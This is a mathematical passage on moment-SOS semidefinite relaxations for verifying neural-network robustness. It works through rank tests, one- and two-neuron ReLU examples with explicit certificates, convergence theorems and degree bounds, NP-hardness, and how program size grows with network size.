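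If every polynomial in the problem has degree at most two, the condition is that M(s) and M(s − 1) have the same rank for some s ≤ d, which makes M(s) a flat extension of M(s − 1). In that case ρ(d) = f_min, and the pseudo-moments in M(s) are the moments of a distribution on finitely many points of K. The number of points equals the rank, and each is a global minimizer. For higher degrees, the test in Magron and Wang compares the ranks of M(s) and M(s − k), where k is half the largest degree, rounded up.

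At order one, the smaller matrix M(0) is the single number 1, so the test requires M(1) to have rank one. Shor's relaxation drops this condition. If the solution satisfies it anyway, then M(1) = vvᵀ, and the entries of v are the coordinates of a minimizer.

At higher orders, equal ranks mean that the columns for the highest-degree monomials are linear combinations of the other columns. Each combination is a polynomial equation that all the minimizers in the distribution satisfy. Magron and Wang illustrate this by minimizing

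f = −(x₁ − 1)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (x₂ − 3)²

subject to each of the three squares being at most 1. (The book prints x₁ in place of x₂ in the last constraint, which would exclude one of its own solutions.) The order-one bound is −3, which also follows from adding the three constraints. The rank of M(1) is 3 and that of M(0) is 1, so the test fails. At order two the bound rises to −2, and M(1) and M(2) both have rank 3. The minimum is therefore exactly −2, and the columns of M(2) give the equations

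x₁² = 3x₁ − 2,  x₁x₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4,  x₂² = 5x₂ − 6.

The equation for x₁² allows x₁ = 1 or 2, and the equation for x₂² allows x₂ = 2 or 3. The equation for x₁x₂ rules out (1, 3), so the three minimizers are (1, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 3).

With many variables, a general algorithm uses linear algebra instead of this elimination. Multiplying 1, x₁ and x₂ by x₁ gives x₁, x₁² and x₁x₂, and the equations let us write each of these as a linear combination of 1, x₁ and x₂, so a 3 × 3 matrix represents multiplication by x₁. Its eigenvalues 1, 2 and 2 are the values of x₁ at the minimizers. The repeated eigenvalue 2 does not distinguish (2, 2) from (2, 3), so the algorithm takes a random linear combination of the matrices for x₁ and x₂. With probability one, this matrix has distinct eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors give both coordinates of each minimizer.

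An extracted minimizer contains a value for every input and neuron of the network. If the margin at the minimizer is zero or negative, its input values are a candidate counterexample to robustness, and running the network on them confirms or refutes it. This check is necessary because the solver's values are approximate. With a sigmoid enclosure or a binarized network, the minimizer may also be a point that the encoding admits but the network cannot produce.

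The rank test can fail even if the bound is exact. In the two-neuron network, every input with x₁ = 1 attains the smallest margin. Averaging over all these inputs gives optimal moments, but the rank of their moment matrices keeps growing with the order because the powers 1, x₂, x₂², … are linearly independent. Interior-point solvers tend to return solutions of the highest possible rank, so they are likely to return such an average instead of the moments of a single minimizer.

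Pseudo-moments that fail the test can still point to a counterexample. The averages E[x₁] and E[x₂] always lie in the input box, so we can run the network on them. If we lower the constant score in the two-neuron example to 1.9, the order-one bound on the margin becomes about −0.514, and the matrix that attains it has rank two, so the test fails. But its average input is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where both neurons output 1 and the margin is −0.1, so the network misclassifies that input.

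## One neuron computed at orders one and two

A single ReLU is small enough to work out both orders by hand. The problem is to minimize 3x/4 − y, where y = ReLU(x) and x is between −1 and 3. The calculation is original, so every step appears below.

The encoding writes the range of x as one quadratic inequality, (x + 1)(3 − x) ≥ 0, or x² ≤ 2x + 3. The neuron adds the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. When the neuron is off, the objective is 3x/4, which has its minimum of −3/4 at x = −1. When it is on, the objective is −x/4, which has the same minimum at x = 3. The true minimum is therefore −3/4, attained at (x, y) = (−1, 0) and (3, 3).

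### Order one gives −7/8

As in the two-neuron network, the ReLU equation gives E[(y − x/2)²] = E[x²]/4, and hence E[y] − E[x]/2 ≤ ½√E[x²]. The range constraint gives E[x²] ≤ 2E[x] + 3, so

E[y] − E[x]/2 ≤ ½√(2E[x] + 3).

With m = E[x], the objective 3m/4 − E[y] is at least m/4 − ½√(2m + 3). This bound is convex in m, and its derivative, 1/4 − 1/(2√(2m + 3)), is zero at m = 1/2, where the square root equals 2. Its minimum is therefore 1/8 − 1 = −7/8.

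To attain this value, each inequality above must hold with equality. That gives E[x²] = 4 and E[y] = 1/4 + 1 = 5/4. It also gives y − x/2 an average of 1 and an average square of 1, so its variance is zero and it behaves like the constant 1. Multiplying y = x/2 + 1 by x and averaging gives E[xy] = 2 + 1/2 = 5/2, and E[y²] has the same value. The moment matrix is

| | 1 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
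| **1** | 1 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| **x** | 1/2 | 4 | 5/2 |
| **y** | 5/4 | 5/2 | 5/2 |

For p = c₀ + c₁x + c₂y it gives

E[p²] = (c₀ + c₁/2 + 5c₂/4)² + (15/4)(c₁ + c₂/2)²,

which is never negative, so the matrix is positive semidefinite. The other conditions hold too: 5/4 is at least 0 and at least 1/2, and the average of (x + 1)(3 − x) is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0.

No distribution on feasible points has these moments. They give y − x/2 mean 1 and variance zero, so any distribution with these moments would have y − x/2 = 1 with probability one. On the graph of the ReLU, y − x/2 equals |x|/2, so x would have to be 2 or −2. Since −2 is outside the range, x would be 2 with probability one, but the moments require x to have mean 1/2.

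A distribution with these moments does exist if we ignore the range. It puts weight 3/8 on the point (−2, 0) and 5/8 on (2, 2), and both points satisfy the ReLU constraints exactly. The product (x + 1)(3 − x) is −5 at the first point and 3 at the second, but order one constrains only the weighted average, and the average here is zero, which is allowed. The relaxation can therefore reach −7/8 by using an input outside the range, whereas in the two-neuron network the inputs were valid and the errors were in the ReLU equations.

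Raghunathan and colleagues give a geometric picture of the one-neuron relaxation. A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products, so we can represent 1, x and y by vectors, using a unit vector e for 1. E[x] is then the projection of the vector for x on e, and E[x²] is the squared length of the vector for x. The range constraint keeps the vector for x inside a circle centred on the line through e. The ReLU equation makes the vectors for y and y − x perpendicular, which puts the vector for y on a circle with the vector for x as its diameter.

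With e = (1, 0), the vectors in the example are (1/2, √15/2) for x and (5/4, √15/4) for y. The vector for x has length 2, but its projection onto e is only 1/2. Its circle therefore has radius 1, so the projection of y can exceed half the projection of x by up to 1. The vector for an actual input value lies along e. Raghunathan and colleagues conclude that constraints keeping E[x²] small tighten the relaxation.

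The dual program proves the same value with the identity

7/8 + 3x/4 − y = ½(y − x/2 − 1)² + ⅛(x + 1)(3 − x) − ½y(y − x).

By weak duality, no order-one certificate can prove more.

### Order two gives −3/4

At order two, the range inequality must also hold on average when multiplied by the square of any linear polynomial. The square (1 − x)² excludes the two-point distribution. It equals 9 at x = −2 and 1 at x = 2, so it gives the infeasible input much more weight. The average of (1 − x)²(x + 1)(3 − x) is then (3/8)(−45) + (5/8)(3) = −15, but it must be nonnegative.

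This doesn't yet settle the matter, because other choices of the third and fourth moments might extend the same matrix. None do. Since E[(y − x/2 − 1)²] = 0 and the order-two moment matrix is positive semidefinite, E[(y − x/2 − 1)q] = 0 for every polynomial q of degree at most two. We can therefore replace y by x/2 + 1 inside an average whenever the remaining factor has degree at most two. Order two requires E[xy(y − x)] = 0, and making the replacement twice turns this into E[x] − E[x³]/4 = 0, so E[x³] = 2. The moment matrix also requires E[x⁴] ≥ E[x²]² = 16. Expanding the product gives

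E[(1 − x)²(x + 1)(3 − x)] = 3 − 4E[x] − 2E[x²] + 4E[x³] − E[x⁴] = 1 − E[x⁴] ≤ −15.

So no extension of the order-one solution is feasible at order two. A certificate shows that the new bound is exact:

3/4 + 3x/4 − y = (3 + 3x − 4y)²/48 + y²(3 − y)²/24
 + (3/16 − y/6 + y²/24)(x + 1)(3 − x) + τ·y(y − x),

where τ = −(20 − 4x − 6y + xy + y²)/24.

We can check it without expanding everything. On the line y = 0, the left side is 3(1 + x)/4. The right side is

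3(1 + x)²/16 + 3(1 + x)(3 − x)/16 = (3/16)(1 + x)·4,

which is the same. On the line y = x, the left side is (3 − x)/4. Every term on the right contains the factor 3 − x, and taking out (3 − x)/48 leaves

(3 − x) + 2x²(3 − x) + (9 − 8x + 2x²)(x + 1) = 12,

because all the powers of x cancel. The right side is therefore 12(3 − x)/48 = (3 − x)/4, as required. A polynomial that vanishes on both lines is a multiple of y(y − x), so some polynomial τ makes the identity hold everywhere, and expansion gives the one above. It has degree two, so no term exceeds the degree limit of four.

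The multiplier of the range constraint must be a sum of squares. It is one, since

3/16 − y/6 + y²/24 = (y − 2)²/24 + 1/48,

which is always at least 1/48. All the terms on the right are then nonnegative at feasible points, and 3x/4 − y ≥ −3/4 follows.

The certificate also determines the minimizers. At a feasible point where the objective is −3/4, every term of the certificate is zero. Since the multiplier is positive, (x + 1)(3 − x) is zero, so x is −1 or 3. Setting the first square to zero gives y = 3(x + 1)/4, which is 0 or 3. The same argument applies to optimal pseudo-moments, so the columns of the moment matrix satisfy x² = 2x + 3 and y = 3(x + 1)/4. The matrices M(1) and M(2) therefore have equal rank, and the rank test confirms that the bound is exact.

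### The triangle closes the same gap

The example does not justify the extra computation that order two requires, because adding one linear inequality to the order-one program also makes its bound exact. The inequality comes from the upper side of the triangle relaxation, which is the line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph, (−1, 0) and (3, 3). It is y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4, which rearranges to 3x/4 − y ≥ −3/4.

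The same is true of any linear objective in x and y, because a linear function has the same minimum on a set as on the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the best convex relaxation of one neuron is the convex hull of its graph. For a ReLU that can switch on or off, this hull is the triangle. So for a single neuron on an interval, a higher order cannot improve the bound once the triangle is present.

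For some objectives, the order-one relaxation is exact without the triangle. In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) look for conditions that make this relaxation exact. Their one-neuron problem bounds only the output, so its objective is y or −y. One of their lemmas assumes a zero bias and an interval with a nonnegative midpoint, as in the example, where the midpoint is 1. On that interval, the order-one upper bound on the output is m/2 + ½√(2m + 3), which grows with m and reaches the true maximum, 3, at m = 3. The gap of 1/8 appears only when the objective combines y with x.

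An interval that lies mostly below zero can produce a gap even when the objective is the output y alone. If x ranges from −5 to 1, the true maximum of y is 1, but the order-one bound is 9/8. A distribution with weight 7/16 on (−2, 0) and 9/16 on (2, 2) attains this bound as its mean value of y. As before, both points lie on the ReLU's graph, but (2, 2) is outside the input range.

### Products across neurons

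A network's linear objective depends on which combinations of neuron outputs can occur together. According to *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), applying the triangle relaxation to each neuron separately gives intrinsically limited bounds. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) explains that single-neuron relaxations ignore how neurons depend on each other, while multi-neuron relaxations constrain a group of neurons jointly.

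In the two-neuron network, with y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), adding the triangles leaves the order-one bound on y₁ + y₂ at 2.414, above the true maximum of 2. Each pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2 and averages 1 in the optimal matrix, so the triangle allows each output to average up to 1.5. Each output averages 1.207 in that matrix, so the matrix already satisfies the triangle constraints and the bound doesn't change.

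Order two adds conditions on the two neurons together. Multiplying the first ReLU equation by y₂ and the second by y₁ gives

E[y₁²y₂] = E[y₁y₂(x₁ + x₂)] and E[y₁y₂²] = E[y₁y₂(x₁ − x₂)].

Both conditions contain the pseudo-moments E[x₁y₁y₂] and E[x₂y₁y₂], so the relaxation can't choose these numbers separately for each neuron. Adding the equations gives

E[y₁y₂(y₁ + y₂ − 2x₁)] = 0.

In the real network, this holds because y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ whenever both neurons are on, and y₁y₂ = 0 otherwise. In both cases that make up the order-one optimum, x₁ = 1, the outputs are 1.707 and 0.707 in some order, and the expression equals 0.5, so the errors cannot cancel when the cases are combined.

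Even so, order two does not make this network's bound exact, and no higher order has a certificate for y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 either. To see why, write x₁ = 1 − u and x₂ = 1 − v near the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1. With the first neuron on, 2 − y₁ − y₂ equals 2u if the second neuron is on and u + v if it is off. Both expressions are zero at the corner, so every term of a certificate must be zero there too. A sum of squares that is zero at a point has no linear part there, so the linear parts can come only from constraints that are zero at the corner, with nonnegative coefficients.

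When the second neuron is on, those constraints contribute multiples of u from 1 − x₁² ≥ 0, of v from 1 − x₂² ≥ 0, and of v − u from y₂ ≥ 0. These add up to 2u only if the last two have coefficient zero. When the neuron is off, y₂ ≥ 0 contributes nothing and y₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂ contributes δ(u − v). The total, 2u + δ(u − v), equals u + v only if δ = −1, and a negative coefficient is not allowed. Putinar's theorem still ensures that the bounds approach 2. The obstruction arises because the second neuron's kink passes through a corner of the input box, whereas the kink at x = 0 in the one-neuron example is strictly inside the range.

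Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, claim exactness at order two for a class of networks with one hidden layer that excludes such cases. In this class, each neuron that can switch may share inputs with at most one other such neuron. Both neurons in a pair must depend on the shared inputs through a single number t, and for every value of t, each neuron's private inputs must be able to switch it on or off. The objective may depend on the inputs only through t and the two private contributions.

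The main step in the proof is geometric. With t rescaled to run from −1 to 1, any allowed combination of t, a neuron's pre-activation and its output is an average of one point at t = −1 and one at t = 1, with weights (1 − t)/2 and (1 + t)/2. Both neurons use the same weights, so their averages combine into a single average of joint points. The convex hull for the pair therefore needs only the hull for each neuron with t included, and no constraint that involves both outputs. Each neuron's hull is tighter than the triangle because the ends of the triangle now move with t.

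The example has pre-activations u₂ + u₁/2 and u₃ − u₁/2, with all inputs between −1 and 1. The part of the objective that involves this pair is u₂ + y₁ + 2y₂, whose true maximum is 4.5. The ordinary triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 5, by direct calculation. With the input box written in quadratic form, the order-one bound is at least 4.508, even with the triangle constraints added. At order two, a solver found a certificate for 4.5 whose coefficients match to within about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

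The general proof is less secure than this example. It applies the one-neuron certificates from the earlier tightness result to every valid linear inequality in t, the pre-activation and the output. In the 2025 version of that result, the one-neuron analysis covers only objectives in the output. The value −7/8 shows that order one can fail when the objective also includes the input. Order two may still succeed for all the inequalities the proof needs, as it did for 3x/4 − y, but this requires a separate argument.

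## What the convergence theorems promise for networks

The hierarchy can converge to the exact minimum f_min asymptotically, meaning that the bounds ρ(d) approach f_min as the order d grows, or finitely, meaning that ρ(d) equals f_min at some order. For ReLU networks with bounded inputs, asymptotic convergence always holds, but finite convergence can fail. The usual three-constraint encoding of a neuron never satisfies the conditions of the best-known theorem that guarantees finite convergence.

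### Bounded inputs and asymptotic convergence

Asymptotic convergence follows from Putinar's theorem. For any ε > 0, f − f_min + ε is strictly positive on K, so it has a certificate of some degree, and the bound at the corresponding order is at least f_min − ε. The theorem assumes the Archimedean condition, which a network with a bounded input box meets once we add the redundant ball constraint N − x₁² − … − xₙ² ≥ 0.

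With quadratic box constraints, a ReLU encoding is Archimedean even without the ball. Each neuron satisfies

z² − y² = (z − y)² − 2y(y − z),

which is a square plus a multiple of the ReLU equation, so y² ≤ z² has a certificate. Since z is an affine function of the previous layer, z² is at most a constant times one plus the squares of that layer's variables, and this inequality has a sum-of-squares proof too. Working forward from the input box therefore bounds every variable. For the two-neuron network, with a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, the result is

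6 − x₁² − x₂² − y₁² − y₂² = 3(1 − x₁²) + 3(1 − x₂²)
 + (y₁ − a)² + (y₂ − b)² − 2y₁(y₁ − a) − 2y₂(y₂ − b).

Multiplying this identity by the square of any polynomial shows that adding the ball constraint with N = 6 would not change the bound at any order.

### When the bound becomes exact

Putinar's theorem leaves open whether any single order gives the exact minimum. In experiments, one often does. To explain why, Nie (2012) proves in *Optimality Conditions and Finite Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy* that an Archimedean problem has finite convergence if three conditions from nonlinear programming hold at every global minimizer u. An inequality g ≥ 0 is active at u if g(u) = 0.

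- Constraint qualification: the gradients of the equations and of the active inequalities are linearly independent at u. The gradient of f at u is then a combination of these gradients, with nonnegative coefficients, called multipliers, on the inequalities.
- Strict complementarity: every active inequality has a strictly positive multiplier.
- Second-order sufficiency: subtract from f the constraints weighted by their multipliers. The resulting function curves strictly upward at u in every direction perpendicular to all the gradients.

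None of the three can be dropped. One of Nie's counterexamples, which he credits to Claus Scheiderer, minimizes x₁x₂ + x₁³ + x₂³ over the triangle x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The minimum is 0, at the origin, where both multipliers are zero, so strict complementarity fails. An exact certificate would have the form

x₁x₂ + x₁³ + x₂³ = σ₀ + σ₁x₁ + σ₂x₂ + σ₃(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The left side has no constant or linear part, so all four multipliers must vanish at the origin. A sum of squares that vanishes at a point has no linear part there, so σ₁x₁ and σ₂x₂ have only terms of degree three or more. The quadratic part x₁x₂ would then have to be a sum of squares, but it is negative at (1, −1).

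Nie also shows that the three conditions hold generically, meaning that for polynomials of given degrees, they hold at every local minimizer unless the coefficients satisfy one of finitely many polynomial equations. Such coefficients have measure zero, so random draws from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one. *Local Versus Global Conditions in Polynomial Optimization* (2015) summarizes the result as finite convergence on an open dense set of input polynomials.

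ReLU encodings all lie outside that set. The gradient of the neuron's equation is

∇[y(y − z)] = y∇(y − z) + (y − z)∇y.

If the neuron is off, then y = 0 and the gradient of y(y − z) equals −z∇y, which is parallel to the gradient of the active inequality y ≥ 0. If the neuron is on, then y = z and the gradient equals y∇(y − z), which is parallel to the gradient of the active inequality y ≥ z. At the kink, where y = z = 0, the gradient is zero. The gradients of the active constraints are therefore linearly dependent at every feasible point, and the constraint qualification fails. This holds for all weights and biases, so retraining the network doesn't help. "Generic" refers to problems in which every coefficient can vary freely, while the coefficients of y(y − z) follow a fixed pattern.

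The failure removes Nie's guarantee, but convergence may still be finite. The one-neuron problem of the previous section violates the constraint qualification and is exact at order two. Nie gives a simpler example, which is to minimize x subject to −x² ≥ 0. The only feasible point is 0, where the constraint's gradient is zero. Yet for every ε > 0,

x + ε = (x + 2ε)²/(4ε) + (−x²)/(4ε),

so order one proves x ≥ −ε for every ε, and its optimal value is exactly 0. No single certificate attains this value.

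For some ReLU networks, the hierarchy converges only asymptotically. Nie proves that finite convergence is impossible if the SOS program attains its optimal value and, at some minimizer, the gradient of f is not a combination of the constraint gradients with nonnegative multipliers on the inequalities. The gradient condition holds if, at a minimizer, a neuron in the last hidden layer is exactly at its kink and its output y has a negative weight in the margin. The gradient of the neuron's equation is zero there, so only y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z can contribute to the y-component of the combination. Both have coefficient +1 on y and nonnegative multipliers, so they cannot produce the negative y-component of the gradient of f.

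This prevents an exact bound for the two-neuron network at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the second neuron is at its kink and y₂ has weight −1 in the margin. Each of the four on/off patterns occurs on an open region of the input box, so the SOS program attains its value and Nie's result applies.

The same network also has infinitely many minimizers. Nie's conditions imply that there are only finitely many (*Copositive matrices, sums of squares and the stability number of a graph*, 2023), so his theorem could not cover such a problem in any encoding. A general test for finite convergence is unlikely to exist, because deciding whether a hierarchy converges finitely is computationally hard (*On the hardness of deciding the finite convergence of Lasserre hierarchies*, 2024). Sparse versions of the hierarchy need further assumptions. *A Characterization for Tightness of the Sparse Moment-SOS Hierarchy*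 (Nie, Qu and colleagues, 2024) mentions problems in which the dense hierarchy converges finitely and the sparse one does not.

### Binary variables

Nie recalls from earlier work that finite convergence also holds, without any optimality conditions, when the problem's equations have only finitely many real solutions. The main case is a problem whose variables are all binary, with xᵢ² = 1 for i = 1, …, n. For such problems, a sufficient order is also known.

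For a point a with entries ±1, let δₐ be the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2. This polynomial has degree n, equals 1 at a, and equals 0 at the other 2ⁿ − 1 binary points. If there are no inequalities, let q be the sum of √(f(a) − f_min)·δₐ over all binary points a. Then q² equals f − f_min at every binary point, so the difference between the two polynomials is a combination of the polynomials xᵢ² − 1. Replacing each xᵢ² by 1 in this difference gives the multipliers without raising the degree. If f has degree at most 2n, this yields a certificate of degree 2n, so the bound is exact by order n.

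Inequalities can require one more order. A point a that violates g ≥ 0 may have f(a) < f_min, and the certificate then needs an extra term cδₐ²g, with c = (f(a) − f_min)/g(a) > 0. If g is linear or quadratic, this term has degree at most 2n + 2. The extra order can be necessary even with one variable. The minimum of x subject to x² = 1 and x ≥ 0 is 1, but order one gives a lower bound of 0, and order two gives 1.

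In a binarized network with ordinary images as input, the neurons are binary but the inputs are continuous, so the equations have infinitely many solutions. The construction still works if every neuron that can switch has a binary variable, and this includes ReLU neurons. For a ReLU neuron, we can use the derivative encoding from the first section and define the output as a product:

v² = v,  (v − 1/2)z ≥ 0,  y = vz.

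Suppose m neurons can switch. Each on/off pattern again has a polynomial δ of degree m in the variables v that equals 1 for that pattern and 0 for all others. For a fixed pattern, the margin is an affine function of the inputs, and the inputs that produce the pattern form a polytope. By Farkas' lemma, an affine function that is nonnegative on a nonempty polytope is a nonnegative constant plus nonnegative multiples of the linear inequalities that define the polytope. If no input produces the pattern, every affine function has such an expression, because the box is bounded. The linear box constraints follow from the quadratic ones through identities such as 1 − x = ½(1 − x)² + ½(1 − x²). Multiplying each pattern's identity by δ² and adding the results gives a certificate for f − f_min of degree at most 2m + 2.

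The bound is therefore exact by order m + 1, however many inputs the network has and wherever its kinks lie. The same argument covers binarized networks, whose margin is constant for each pattern. For the two-neuron network, the certificate is

2 − y₁ − y₂ = 2v₁²v₂²(1 − x₁) + v₁²(1 − v₂)²(2 − x₁ − x₂)
 + (1 − v₁)²v₂²(2 − x₁ + x₂) + 2(1 − v₁)²(1 − v₂)²,

which holds whenever v₁ and v₂ are binary, y₁ = v₁(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = v₂(x₁ − x₂). After the box identities replace the linear factors, every term has degree at most six. Order three thus proves y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, which no order proves in the three-constraint encoding.

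This guarantee has little practical use for larger networks, because the certificate has one term for each of the 2ᵐ patterns, which amounts to checking every pattern inside a single semidefinite program. For the digit network with 350 neurons, the guaranteed order could be as high as 351.

### How fast the bounds converge

Convergence-rate theorems bound the certificate's degree in terms of how close f comes to zero on K. Let κ be the largest absolute value of f on a box around K, divided by the minimum of f on K. If the minimum is 1% of the largest absolute value, κ is 100.

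For a long time the best general bound was exponential in a power of κ. Baldi and Mourrain (2021), in *On the Effective Putinar's Positivstellensatz and Moment Approximation*, proved the first general bound that is polynomial in κ. Its exponent depends on the Łojasiewicz exponent L of the constraints, which measures how well small violations reveal that a point is close to K. Precisely, L is a number for which

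dist(x, K)ᴸ ≤ c·G(x)

holds on the surrounding box, where G(x) is the largest violation of any constraint at x and c is a constant. Heijmans-Kuryatnikova, Vera and Zuluaga (2026), in *Degree Bounds for Positivstellensätze of general semialgebraic sets*, compare the successive results. Baldi and Mourrain's exponent is 2.5nL, so it grows with the number of variables n. Baldi, Mourrain and Parusiński (2022), in *On Łojasiewicz Inequalities and the Effective Putinar's Positivstellensatz*, removed n from the exponent, which became 7L + 3, and Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues lower it to 2L.

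When the constraint qualification holds throughout K, L is 1. ReLU encodings violate that condition, and for them L is 2. If the ReLU equation is written as a pair of inequalities, the point z = 0, y = ε satisfies y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z and violates the equation by only ε², but its distance from the graph is proportional to ε. L must therefore be at least 2.

L need not be larger than 2. If y exceeds max(z, 0) by r, then y and y − z are both at least r, so the equation y(y − z) = 0 is violated by at least r². If y is below max(z, 0), one of the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z is violated by exactly the difference. Each neuron's error is therefore at most a constant times the square root of the largest violation. The ReLU does not enlarge errors from earlier layers, and each affine map enlarges them by at most a fixed factor, so the same bound holds, with a different constant, for a network of any fixed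 depth. The exponent 2L is therefore 4.

The preprint *Sharp Degree Bounds for Putinar Certificates in Terms of the Positivity Margin* (Zhao and Gan, 2026) claims a much better rate. Its bound on the certificate degree is a constant times √κ·log²(2κ) for any fixed Archimedean description and any fixed degree of f, whatever the value of L. For κ = 100, the factor κ⁴ is 100 million, while √κ·log²(2κ) is about 280. The two bounds have different constants, so these figures compare only how the bounds scale.

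Zhao and Gan also give a matching lower bound. On a specially constructed set in three variables, certificates for u + ε need a degree proportional to ε^(−1/2)·log²(1/ε) as ε shrinks, so no better rate can hold for all Archimedean problems. The set does not encode a network, and the hierarchy may converge faster on particular networks.

The constants in these general bounds depend on the constraints, and hence on the network. The theorems therefore describe how the degree grows as the margin of a fixed network shrinks, but not how it grows with network size.

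Explicit dependence on n is available for simpler sets, such as the box [−1, 1]ⁿ. If certificates may multiply constraints together, a bound by Monique Laurent and Lucas Slot, which Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues restate, gives a degree proportional to √κ, with a factor that is polynomial in n when the degree of f is fixed. For Lasserre's form, without products, Gribling, de Klerk and Vera (2026), in *Squared polynomial approximation kernels for the hypercube*, prove that for f of degree k the error at order r is at most

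c·n³k²·‖f‖·(log₂ r)³/r²,

where c is at most 70,458 and ‖f‖ is the sum of the absolute coefficients of f in a basis of Chebyshev polynomials. This improves a bound by Baldi and Slot, in which the error falls like 1/r. Ignoring the logarithm and any growth in ‖f‖, keeping the error fixed requires an order proportional to n^1.5.

The theorem applies only when the order r is large enough that r/log₂ r is at least a constant times n²k². The constant in the proof can be as large as 540, in which case even a quadratic polynomial in two variables needs an order of about 150,000. Gribling and colleagues report that the slowest known example on the box converges like 1/r⁸, which is much faster than the theorem guarantees. The result also does not carry over directly to networks, because their hidden variables must satisfy the activation constraints and so the feasible set is not a box.

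### Why no fixed order suffices

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. We can show this by reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause contains three literals, which are variables or their negations, and is satisfied when at least one of them is true.

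Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and its negation becomes 1 − xᵢ. Each clause with literals ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ becomes the neuron ReLU(1 − ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ − ℓ₃), which at a 0/1 assignment outputs 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if it is not. Each variable also contributes the term xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1), which equals the smaller of xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ, so it is zero only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. F is the sum of the clause neurons and the variable terms.

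F is 0 at any assignment that satisfies the formula, and if no assignment does, F is at least 1 everywhere. In the second case, let p be the sum of the terms for the variables, which is the total change needed to round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded assignment violates some clause, so all three literals in that clause are 0 after rounding. Before rounding, those literals added up to at most p, so the clause's neuron outputs at least 1 − p. Hence F ≥ p + (1 − p) = 1.

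A network with margin F − 1/2 therefore has a smallest margin of −1/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/2 if it is not, so deciding whether the network is robust is as hard as solving 3-SAT.

For a fixed order d, the semidefinite program grows polynomially with the network, and solvers can approximate its value in polynomial time. If some fixed order gave a bound of at least 1/4 for every robust network in this family, we could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, every fixed order fails to give that bound for some robust networks in the family, and verifying larger networks requires higher orders in the worst case.

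Tiny margins are not the reason, because the smallest margin of a robust network in this family is at least 1/2. Since F also never exceeds the number of clauses plus n/2, κ grows only in proportion to the size of the formula.

### Proving only the sign

Worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how hard a particular network and input are to verify, and verification usually requires only determining whether the smallest margin is positive, not computing its exact value. If the margin is positive, asymptotic convergence ensures that the lower bound is positive from some finite order on. Finite convergence would matter only if the smallest margin were exactly zero, and in that case no valid lower bound is positive.

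For example, the order-one relaxation does not prove the two-neuron network robust when the constant score is 2.2. Some higher order must prove it, even though no order gives the exact margin in the three-constraint encoding.

An order is therefore sufficient to verify an input when its error is smaller than the true margin. For the digit images that the first-order relaxation left undecided, the convergence theorems don't give a usable estimate of the order required. A verifier can raise the order until the bound becomes positive or the program no longer fits in memory.

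## How fast the semidefinite programs grow

On a large workstation, a standard solver runs out of memory at order two once a network has more than about 45 variables, counting inputs and neurons. We can predict this limit from the number of monomials alone.

### Counting monomials

The moment matrix M(d) has one row for each monomial of degree at most d in the n variables. Each monomial can be brought to degree exactly d by multiplying it by powers of a dummy variable equal to 1, so it corresponds to a choice of d factors from n + 1 variables, with repetition allowed. There are C(n + d, d) such choices, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. The relaxation also has one pseudo-moment for each monomial of degree at most 2d, so by the same argument it has C(n + 2d, 2d) pseudo-moments, including E[1].

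| Network | Variables | Side, order one | Pseudo-moments, order one | Side, order two | Pseudo-moments, order two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron with one input | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Eight layers of eight neurons, two inputs | 66 | 67 | 2,278 | 2,278 | 916,895 |
| Image classifier, 784 inputs and 500 neurons | 1,284 | 1,285 | 826,255 | 826,255 | about 1.1 × 10¹¹ |

Moving from order one to order two multiplies the side of the moment matrix by (n + 2)/2, so the step adds more computation for larger networks. At order two, the side grows like n²/2 and the number of pseudo-moments like n⁴/24. Doubling the number of variables therefore multiplies the number of pseudo-moments by about 16.

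The constraints add less to the size of the program. In the eight-layer network, the two box constraints and the two inequalities per neuron give 130 localizing matrices at order two, each 67 by 67. Each of the 64 ReLU equations must also hold when multiplied by each of 2,278 monomials, which gives 145,792 linear equations.

*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) shrinks its order-one programs by substituting out the neurons that cannot switch within the input box. At order two, the image classifier's program would still be too large after this substitution. If only 100 of the classifier's 500 neurons could switch, 884 variables would remain, most of them inputs, and the matrix would have side 392,055.

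### Time and memory in an interior-point solver

Most general-purpose solvers for semidefinite programs use interior-point methods. Magron and Wang describe the version in MOSEK, a commercial solver that works on the moment and SOS programs together. It holds a moment matrix M and a Gram matrix Q, and a similar pair for each inequality, and keeps them all positive definite. The gap between the two programs' values, E[f] − t, equals the sum of the traces of MQ over all the pairs. The solver moves each product towards μ times the identity matrix and reduces μ towards zero, which closes this gap.

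Each iteration solves a linear system for the changes in all the unknowns. If the program has m linear equations, elimination reduces this to an m × m system, and in a dense relaxation almost all its entries are nonzero. The solver stores m² numbers and needs about m³/3 multiplications to factor the system. Operations on a moment matrix of side N take a number of multiplications proportional to N³, which at order two is much smaller than the number needed for the factorization.

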